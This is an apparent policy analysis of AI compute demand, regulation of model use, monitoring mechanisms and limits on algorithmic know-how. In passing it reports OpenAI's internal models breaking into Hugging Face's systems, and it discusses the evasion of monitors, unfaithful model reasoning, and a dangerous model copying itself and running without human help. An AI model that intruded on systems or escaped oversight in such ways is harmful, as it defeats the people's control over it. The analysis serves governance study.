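When DeepSeek's efficient models became famous in early 2025, Epoch AI argued that spending on compute would probably rise, while many commentators predicted that demand for high-performance chips would fall. Epoch AI didn't rely on the comparison with coal. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound is too small to increase total energy use. Better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money, for example, although water efficiency has often led people to use more water.

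Epoch AI's argument depends instead on how readily buyers replace other goods and services with AI when AI gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, AI is a "gross substitute" for other goods, and its share of total spending grows as its price falls. If it is below 1, AI is a "gross complement", and buyers use more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it. For example, a company that replaces call-centre staff with AI can keep shifting its wage bill to AI for years, while one that only wants its annual report translated needs that done once. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity is close to the e in the formula.

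The cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. As computation got cheaper, spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI attributes the decline to markets filling up, since a second mobile phone adds little for someone who already has one.

AI could follow the same path if it stopped improving at the level of chatbots, but Epoch AI expects it to replace human labour on a large scale. If AI could do every job, spending on compute might approach what employers now pay in wages, which is about 60% of American GDP. Spending on all computing hardware was 0.6% of GDP when Epoch AI made the argument. That hundredfold rise is the most speculative part of the case. The more modest claim is that demand stays elastic as long as AI keeps gaining abilities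 that open up new uses.

Some kinds of algorithmic progress increase demand for compute more than others. A method that also works in the largest training runs gives leading companies a reason to make those runs larger. Distillation mostly helps others match models that already exist, so it gives leading companies less reason to expand.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reasoning models' demand for compute has no natural saturation point as long as more compute improves their performance. But Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising beyond some number of tokens. Demand for compute on any one task can therefore stop growing, and further growth has to come from new tasks or from models that can use longer reasoning.

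### Estimates of the elasticity

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of e for the whole AI market. The most careful study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could separate the effect of price from that of quality. They found that a 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more tokens.

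That figure is barely above 1, and it includes customers who moved from one host to another, which doesn't increase total use. Some of the response may not come from customers at all, because OpenRouter's software can automatically send requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the market-wide elasticity must be substantially smaller and that their results are evidence against a short-run Jevons effect. They didn't rule out an effect over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI.

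Large discounts in the summer of 2026 produced a similar pattern. For most of a 19-day period, OpenRouter's customers paid 60% less for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 90% less for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use grew 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. These increases imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1, so customers spent more on both models despite the lower prices. The models' newness explains little of the growth, because use of GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same day without a discount, grew only 11%. However, about three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models.

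Other estimates are far lower. Anthropic compared the tasks that businesses gave its Claude models in August 2025 and found that tasks costing 1% more were 0.29% less common, after adjusting for the type of task. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. Neither study tracked how use changed when a price changed. Better models also tend to cost more, which hides some of customers' response to price. When Demirer and colleagues ignored differences in quality between models, their own estimate fell by half, to 0.55.

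The short-run elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably below 1. The long-run figure, which matters more for policy, is unknown.

### Prices, use and spending in 2025 and 2026

Token use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the consulting firm Bain's finding that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed grew by 450%. Total spending on tokens therefore rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

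Customers also used much of the savings to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025.

AI companies' spending on compute has grown even faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs for compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies expected to invest almost $700 billion in AI during 2026 and still weren't buying enough compute to meet demand.

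Spending can rise because chips get more expensive, so the amount of compute is a better test of the formula. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× on a measure that also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

The monthly figures from 2026 are less consistent. Flight (2026), in *Elastic Expectations*, an analysis for the trading firm Citadel Securities, reported that token prices had fallen 40% since the end of June. In July, AI spending per employee rose 49% at the 1% of companies that spend most, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Flight took this as tentative evidence that demand is elastic. But in August the same group cut its spending per employee by nearly 10% while prices kept falling, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

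Neither month isolates the effect of efficiency on demand. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that average prices fell partly because companies had moved to simpler models. AI companies had also cut prices under pressure from competitors, and a price cut that comes out of profits doesn't mean that a task takes less compute.

Chip rents are also mixed evidence. They fell along with token prices until mid-June, which suggested weak demand, then recovered while token prices kept falling. By August, rents for Nvidia's newer B200 chip had passed their May peak. H100 rents had fallen 41% and then risen 20% from their low, which left them about 30% below their peak.

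### Why rising totals don't prove the effect

If lower prices had caused all the growth that Bain measured, e would be about 2.5, far higher than any direct estimate. But much else changed in 2025. If better models and new customers would have tripled token use even at the old prices, lower prices explain only the remaining factor of 1.8, and e is about 0.9. In that case, efficiency slightly reduced the demand for compute.

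Better models probably caused much of the growth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that coding agents had become good enough for many more jobs in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Customers were paying for something that hadn't been available before at any price. Agents also use more tokens per request than chatbots do. Investors added to the growth in compute by financing data centres for demand they expected later, and Anthropic's spending grew partly because it was overtaking OpenAI in revenue.

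As Epoch AI argues, rising investment shows that algorithmic progress does not always reduce spending on compute. But compute might have grown even faster if every task had stayed as expensive as it was in 2023.

The formula also omits an effect in the other direction. It treats a task as the same product before and after the efficiency gain, but algorithmic progress also improves the best models, so some of the demand that seems to come from new capabilities is a result of better algorithms. Algorithmic progress as a whole has probably increased total demand for compute so far, but more by making AI useful for new work than by making old work cheaper.

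### What high demand does for governance

Strong demand makes chip controls more effective, because a restricted buyer has to compete with other buyers for chips. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes Anthropic as so short of compute in spring 2026 that it sought capacity from its rival xAI. Scarcity also weakens the objection that export controls reduce sales. A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill loses little revenue in the short run when the government forbids it to serve some customers, though it may still lose a foreign market to local suppliers over time.

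High demand also leads companies to keep building sites that are worth monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100s, or 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. At half their peak speed, that many H100s would reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. An inspector who watched only the largest sites would miss a training run there that crossed the threshold.

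When chips are scarce, the cost of matching an old capability still falls, but more slowly. Suppose the supply of chips is fixed, every kind of AI work takes a tenth as much compute each year, and the elasticity e is 1.5. Rents would then rise 2.2 times a year. A training run that costs $17 million today would cost about $3.7 million to match after one year and $790,000 after two, compared with $170,000 after two years if rents stayed constant. In this model, an efficiency gain of A changes the cost of a fixed task by a factor of A^(−1/e), which is below 1 for any positive elasticity. Rents would have to rise tenfold a year to cancel the efficiency gain in this example, and the 2026 figures show no increase close to that.

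Leicht makes the same distinction for the use of models. Better efficiency may make the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos very cheap within a year, but it won't make Mythos's successor cheaper than Mythos. Prices in late 2026 show how much the gap between expensive and cheap models can widen. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, reported that two of Google's Gemini 4 models would double in price on 1 December, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Strong demand for chips helps a government that wants to limit how much work a rival's best models can do, but it does almost nothing to keep the hacking abilities of last year's models away from a small group.

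The scarcity may not last. You and Bye calculate that if leading AI companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the current size of the world economy in about six years, so growth must slow before then unless AI transforms the economy. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be at risk if token prices fall. The bonds finance companies that borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants. Owners of half-empty data centres would have to cut rents and might vet customers less carefully. Restricted companies could then rent compute more easily, while the cost of matching older models fell even faster.

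## Can governments regulate the running of models directly?

Governments could impose requirements on the large-scale use of AI models, much as they now do on large training runs. The companies that run most models already keep many of the records such rules would need. But those records cover only what happens on the companies' own chips, and anyone with a small server can download a model and run it there.

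### Five things a rule could cover

A rule on running models needs something to measure, and each option suits a different harm.

| What the rule covers | Quantity | Who would measure it | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre | Peak speed of its chips | The owner, or inspectors who count chips | A restricted country or secret project gathering large capacity |
| A cloud customer | Chip-hours or tokens bought | The cloud provider or AI company | An unknown group doing harmful work on a large scale |
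| A model's total deployment | Compute used by all copies of the model | The developer and every other host | Effects that grow with the number of copies, such as mass fraud |
| A single task | Compute used on one request or job | The company serving the model | Dangerous abilities that appear only after long reasoning |
| A company's internal use | Which models staff use, for what, and how much | The developer | A powerful model causing harm or speeding up AI research out of public view |

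A data centre's capacity is the easiest quantity to check because inspectors can count chips. According to Ansari, President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. About 101,000 H100s reach that computing speed. The November 2026 licence rule on remote chip use sets a much lower limit, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

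A data centre's computing capacity doesn't show whether its owner is training models or running them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could still carry a 1,000-token answer, which takes up only a few kilobytes. But chips working together to train a model with 100 billion parameters have to exchange corrections to every parameter, or about 200 GB at two bytes each. Each group could therefore run models but couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

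A model's total deployment is much harder to measure, because doing so requires knowing about every copy. Scher and Thiergart's most promising idea is to keep the weights inside one secure, closely monitored data centre. This can't work for a model whose weights are already public.

For single tasks, Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the EU's code of practice. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full logs of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Testing at the largest budget is the most useful of the three. It doesn't require anyone to monitor customers, and a test at a low budget can badly underestimate a model's capabilities. Small models that reason at length can outperform models 14 times larger that run at standard settings.

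A limit on each call wouldn't limit an agent's total compute, because an agent may make hundreds of calls. The hard example task from earlier sections consists of 100 attempts, so a regulator looking at one call would see 1% of it. Because users control how long an open-weight model runs, Caparelli Piochi asks only that developers of these models disclose the budget in the documentation.

### What cloud providers can check

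Cloud providers already know a good deal about their customers because they bill them. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would require providers to verify who a large customer is, who owns it and what it plans to do. Biden's order included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. H100s running at half their peak speed take about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the first warning came at a tenth of that, the provider would contact the customer after 5.6 million chip-hours.

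Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud providers a broader role as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off those who break the rules. One weakness is that a customer can divide its work among several providers, so someone would have to combine the providers' records.

### From a few long jobs to millions of requests

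Customer checks suit training because a large run uses thousands of chips for weeks under one contract. Running models involves answering a huge number of short requests, many sent automatically by software. Cloud providers could apply similar checks to these requests, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how.

The first difficulty is that harmful use can require far less compute than ordinary business use. Each hard task in the example takes about 56 chip-hours, so a customer could complete 100,000 of them before reaching the warning at 5.6 million chip-hours. A warning set low enough to flag a few dozen harmful tasks would also flag a great many ordinary businesses.

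Most users of closed models buy tokens from an AI company rather than renting chips. That company may itself rent the chips, so the cloud provider may know only the AI company, which then has to do the checking instead. The AI company has detailed records. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report the tokens used in each request and limit how fast customers can send requests. In May 2026, Anthropic's limits ranged from 50 requests a minute for its lowest paid tier to 4,000 for a much higher one.

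Buyers are harder to identify when they make small purchases. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which could easily pass for normal use. A limit on each account would not have revealed the total or the real buyer. To find such campaigns, a company has to look for patterns across accounts, and competing companies may have to share what they find.

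### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, is the most complete survey of the available tools. It covers twenty mechanisms and relies mainly on the public documentation of the four companies above. Monitoring mechanisms record what a model is doing, verification mechanisms help others check those records, and enforcement mechanisms restrict what the model or its users can do.

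| Function | Mechanisms | Commercial components in use | Examples in use | Furthest from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Token counts, customer identity records | Energy use per request |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | Signed records of an agent's tool use, reports of capability tests | Mathematical proof of which model gave an answer |
| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | Output filters, request limits, account suspension | None |

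Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms therefore have components in commercial use, but companies built these products for billing, security and customer service, and can withdraw them. OpenAI, for example, had scheduled an evaluation platform in the survey to shut down on 30 November 2026. The ratings are also largely one researcher's judgement, although a second person independently rated seven mechanisms and agreed on five.

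Verification is the weakest part. A company can use the signed records to confirm that its own model produced them, but outsiders can't check them independently. Test reports depend on the honesty of whoever writes them, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Researchers have developed stronger methods. A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, can prove which software it ran, but none of the four companies offers this for requests to its leading models. Mathematical proofs are still far too slow for large models.

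Ansari then assessed how well each mechanism would work against four kinds of opponent: the model's developer, the organisation that runs it (the deployer), a user, and someone who fine-tunes it, each with low, medium or high resources. The mechanisms work best against users with few resources, with 13 of the 20 rated adequate. Six are adequate against users with moderate resources, and three against users with the resources of a state.

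Of the twenty mechanisms, three offer partial protection against a state that runs models itself, and the other 17 are inadequate. Most of the mechanisms operate on a company's platform, which a state with its own chips doesn't need. Fine-tuning can also remove safety behaviour that a developer trained into a model. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or the power to suspend an account, can still work after fine-tuning if someone else operates them.

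Given these results, governments could reasonably use the mechanisms to regulate domestic companies that mostly cooperate. A treaty between rivals would need inspections or controls on the chips themselves.

### Which uses are large enough to notice?

The table shows how many of the example's hard tasks a group could complete in a week, assuming its H100s run at 10% of peak speed and cost $3 an hour each.

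| H100s | Hard tasks a week | Weekly rent | Above the November 2026 limit? | Above the limit in Biden's order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | $4,000 | No | No |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | $2.5 million | Yes | No |
| 200,000 | 600,000 | $100 million | Yes | Yes, with fast enough networking |

The two limits come from rules with narrower purposes, but they indicate the scale involved. A project with 5,000 chips needs a large contract or its own data centre, so a regulator has someone to ask about it. Such a project could search thousands of programs for security flaws at once, or run a large fraud operation. These harms grow with the amount of work done, so limiting compute limits the damage.

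The eight-chip project runs on a single server. If the group rents it, the provider has a name and a payment record but little reason to investigate further. If the group owns the server and runs an open-weight model on it, no company can count the tokens, filter the answers or suspend the account. Twenty-four tasks may be enough for someone who needs only a few good answers, and rules on running models can do almost nothing about this case.

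One server will be able to run a growing number of harmful uses. If the compute needed per task falls 10× a year, eight chips will complete 240 such tasks a week next year and 2,400 the year after. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that distillation moves capable models onto hardware that no central authority can observe. Ansari adds that any tool that detects dangerous use by how much compute it takes will become less accurate as algorithms improve.

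### Privacy, cost and ordinary use

A government that monitors individual requests could learn about people's health, legal problems and political views. Ansari compares this to surveillance of communications and finds it unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow as much monitoring as enforcement needs.

Regulators could reduce the intrusion by counting chip-hours or tokens without reading the requests, as in Egan and Heim's proposal. But they couldn't tell from a count what a model was being used for, since a drug company and a group designing a weapon might use the same number of tokens. AI companies already keep some content to detect abuse. OpenAI's default is 30 days, and Google's standard period is 90 days. A law could leave the content with the company and require it to report only serious cases, although users would then have to trust the company's judgement.

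Cost is a much stronger objection to advanced verification or human review of flagged requests than to counting usage, which companies already meter for billing. Ansari cites a proposal by O'Keefe and Frazier to delay some rules until AI can automate enough compliance work to make them affordable.

The burden on ordinary users depends on the threshold. Suppose a company must identify and question any customer who uses more than 10^23 FLOP a month. That equals 5,000 hard tasks, or about $850,000 of computing. A software firm with 250 engineers would reach the threshold if each engineer gave an agent one such task every working day. Raising the threshold tenfold would exempt most firms of that size, but more firms would cross it as they gave agents more work. A fixed usage threshold would therefore become less accurate each year, much like a fixed training threshold, with more false alarms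 and more misses.

Most countries have no large training runs to regulate, which is one argument for accepting some of these drawbacks. Ansari notes that much of the world may have real influence only at the stage when models are used.

### Laws on models that companies keep to themselves

The thresholds in the EU, California and New York still count only training compute. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with transparency and safety laws for leading AI models. Some laws do regulate the running of models, through duties on internal use.

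California's SB 53 is the clearest example. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*). This duty applies even if the developer keeps a covered model private.

Whether the EU can regulate the running of a model directly depends on the AI Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, which is a model combined with the software and permissions it needs to do useful work. The act applies to a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the market, and to a system when the provider sells it or puts it into service, which may include the provider's own use. Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, says that a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.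 Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument that the act covers models used internally, since employees nearly always use a model as part of such a system.

But the same recital exempts models used purely for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. The act also exempts research and development before a model or system enters use, as well as systems built solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the scientific exemption is narrow and would probably cover a small model trained to study how neural networks work, but not a system that improves a company's next product.

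The European Commission also says that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. This applies when the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. An AI system that writes much of a company's commercial software would seem to meet this test, while an experimental research agent might not. The Commission's reading isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the act covers internal use, but Ansari treats it as largely settled.

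Pistillo's arguments also depend on someone using the system, or its output, in the EU. If an American company used an unreleased model only in California and never shared the results with staff in Europe, the act probably wouldn't apply. The Commission might learn about this use if the company later released the model in Europe, because the code of practice asks companies that sign it to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models.

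By then the information may be months old. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Internal models can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's report on the incident found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role.

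Internal use can also take a lot of compute. In 2025, OpenAI set a goal of running an automated research assistant on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026. At 10% of peak speed, 200,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations every two months, which equals the training threshold in California and New York. Much of that compute might never count toward a threshold. The EU's method, for example, excludes exploratory research.

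In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a rule would avoid most of the problems with monitoring customers, because it would apply to a few companies that already know which models their staff use and wouldn't require anyone to read the public's requests. The government would still need a way to check the disclosures, such as inspections or protection for whistleblowers.

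## Should control move from chips to algorithmic know-how?

A method that cuts the compute needed for a capability tenfold helps a developer as much as having ten times more chips, and customs checks can't stop it from crossing a border. Some researchers therefore want governments to protect or restrict know-how as well as hardware. That could mean controls on training methods, the people who understand them, or the weights of finished models.

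Weights are the easiest of these to guard because they are large files. The best open-weight models take up about 1 TB, according to *The Closing Window*. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy that in a little over two hours, but a company can keep its weights on a few well-defended machines and watch for large transfers. A training method is harder to guard because it may fit in a few pages, or an engineer may remember it after changing jobs.

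### From company secrecy to limits on research

The table runs from the mildest measure to the most severe.

| Measure | What it would control | How know-how could still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Company secrecy and security | Weights and unpublished methods | Theft and staff moves |
| Delayed publication | Papers on new methods | Others find the method themselves |
| Export rules | Weights, and knowledge shared with foreign nationals | Open-weight releases and published papers |
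| Limits on model access | Answers from the strongest models | Resellers and false accounts |
| Internationally agreed limits on research | Work on better general-purpose methods | A secret programme |

Good security might postpone the need for harsher measures. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if strict chip controls and very strong protection of weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least in the short term. A pause by the United States alone would have a similar time limit.

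Export law already covers more than hardware. The Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Framework covered the weights of some closed models. Under the older "deemed export" rule, an American company needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national, even one working in its own office. If the government applied that rule to training methods, it would affect many of the people who develop them. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Keeping them away from the leading work would give them a reason to go home and take what they know with them.

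### A treaty that restricts research

The most detailed plan for limiting research comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

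The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

Better algorithms would erode all of these limits, so the treaty also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across many small sites, and on improving AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal. An international body would decide which restricted work governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Member states couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

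Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They worry about the steady fall in the compute needed, and also that a single invention could bring years of progress without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer equaled about two years of progress. An approach to AI unlike today's might also need far fewer chips.

The restrictions wouldn't have to work perfectly to make a difference. Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today.

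| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until it takes 10^24 FLOP | Time until it takes 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3× | 4 years | 8 years |
| 1.5× | 11 years | 23 years |

In the last column, anyone with 16 unmonitored H100s could train the model in a week. The bottom row is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much a research ban would slow progress.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), another proposal for a global pause, does not restrict research. Instead, a panel of experts would revise the training limit when broad tests showed that models could reach a given performance with less compute. This would spare scientists much supervision. But if the compute needed fell 10× a year, the panel would soon have to lower the limit so far that it covered machines inspectors could not find.

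Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on people to detect banned research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Interviewing all of them once a year would take 20 interviews every working day. Extending the interviews to everyone who attends the top AI conferences, about 70,000 people, would take 280 a day. Governments would also track where researchers work, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they monitor, since a new method would suggest that someone had broken the ban.

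### "The Closing Window"

Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, published *The Closing Window* in August 2026. It takes this treaty as its model and examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett describes 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, including states refusing inspections, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them.

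Barnett rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress; new approaches to AI, including greater reliance on inference; training a dangerous model; releasing its weights; and releasing a dangerous model that can copy itself and run without human help. Even an unreleased dangerous model causes lasting trouble, because no one can prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

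A breakdown in research restrictions gets the milder rating of "difficult", but its effects can be permanent. If a ban lapsed for three years and then resumed, the methods researchers had found in the meantime would remain available. Barnett expects any pause longer than a few months to need some limits on research.

Each government would also have to convince the others that it had no secret programme. A state that refuses to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres will probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too. Its rivals would then have reason to suspect it even if it had no such programme. But Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers in secret because there are so few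 of them.

The small number of people involved also makes a programme easier to hide. The DeepSeek-V3 paper lists 199 authors, so a state might need to conceal only about 200 people, and some discoveries take far fewer. Together, the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 1/250 of the compute at which the treaty's monitoring begins, so inspectors watching chips would have missed them. But a hidden team would need a large cluster to test its method at scale, and the cluster would be much harder to conceal. Limits on research are therefore more plausible as an addition to chip controls than as a replacement.

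For now, Barnett recommends only preparatory steps. Governments should track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor chips, require companies to report on their models' abilities, and begin talks between the United States and China. These steps would cost little, but none of them slows research. By Barnett's own ratings, they would protect against losses that could be reversed while one of the irreversible losses continued.

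### How quickly methods spread

Companies already try to keep their best methods secret, and their record suggests that secrecy usually delays competitors by months. Several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's essay on the subject, had heard secondhand that Anthropic built one about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, was close to a natural experiment in delayed publication. Outsiders initially knew only its broad design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar model, RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Ho roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took half as much compute to train. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the academics.

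Both cases began with a public demonstration. Once competitors know that something is possible, they can put their best people on it. Ho compares this to runners breaking the four-minute mile once one had done it. Researchers also take ideas to new employers. A method that a company uses privately, without announcing what it achieves, might stay secret for much longer. There is little evidence about such cases, because outsiders learn of these methods only if they stop being secret.

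Published methods spread even more widely. In the catalogue of innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 listed for its model, while other organisations had published the remaining 12. If they had withheld those papers, DeepSeek would have had to rediscover the methods or do without them.

Keeping an algorithmic method secret for six months has some value to a leading company. A competitor whose methods are six months old needs about 3.2 times as much compute to match the leader if efficiency improves 10× a year, or 1.7 times as much if it improves 3× a year. For a government trying to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, the same secrecy postpones the problem by only about six months.

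### What secrecy would cost

To look for flaws and suggest repairs, independent safety researchers need to know how developers train their models. A broad research ban could also prohibit safety work, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. The treaty's research body would have to decide case by case which effect matters more.

Secrecy would also protect the largest companies from competition. Ho observes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the field's most important advances, including modern language models and reasoning models. Smaller developers depend on learning about such work. Regulators would lose much of the public evidence on how fast algorithms improve, which they need to set thresholds. Examining medium-sized training runs, as Scher and colleagues propose, would replace some of that evidence.

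In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing. The closest precedent for such a restriction is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. In 1979, the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional. A ban on publishing training methods would face the same unsettled question, and the government would find it harder to show that a paper on a topic like data filtering endangers the country than an article on hydrogen bombs.

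### Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge

Nuclear secrecy was backed by a physical barrier, because someone who learned how to design a bomb still needed enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce and difficult to make. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so leaks of those methods weaken the physical barrier too. Governments also produced most nuclear secrets in their own laboratories, whereas private companies and universities already hold the know-how in AI.

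The United States also treated encryption as a military technology and restricted its export until 1996. Like AI methods, encryption was mathematics with large commercial uses, and the government gave up most of the controls as businesses came to depend on encryption. A 1951 law that lets agencies keep patent applications secret has lasted longer, and the government has used it on hundreds of cryptography patents. But the law covers only inventors who apply for a patent, and an AI company can keep its method secret instead.

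Voluntary restraint has worked when scientists feared the experiments themselves. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain kinds of genetic engineering, such as copying genes for toxins. AI researchers would find it harder to agree, because their employers sell the methods in question.

The precedent for paying people is more promising. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year. Paying that to all 5,000 technical staff in Scher and colleagues' estimate would cost $1.75 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing in a single recent quarter. Money would not be the main obstacle, even though senior researchers earn far more and new researchers would keep graduating.

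### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A practical test of these ideas began this month, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

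*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It was unclear whether all of them had complied. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The National Security Agency was considering rules that would require security clearances for such research and give the agency a first look at the results. It was also considering limits on customers' use of commercial AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

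The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to this kind of pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but not slower discovery. She argues that cryptographers trust codes that have survived attacks, and that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but she is not alone in objecting. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry leaders and independent experts also say research controls would harm national security.

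Goldwasser's point about containment applies just as well to training methods, as RoseTTAFold and the copies of o1 suggest. The point that attacks make codes stronger applies less well. When someone shows that a code is weak, its users can switch to a better one, but publishing a cheaper way to train a dangerous model doesn't help anyone fix a weakness.

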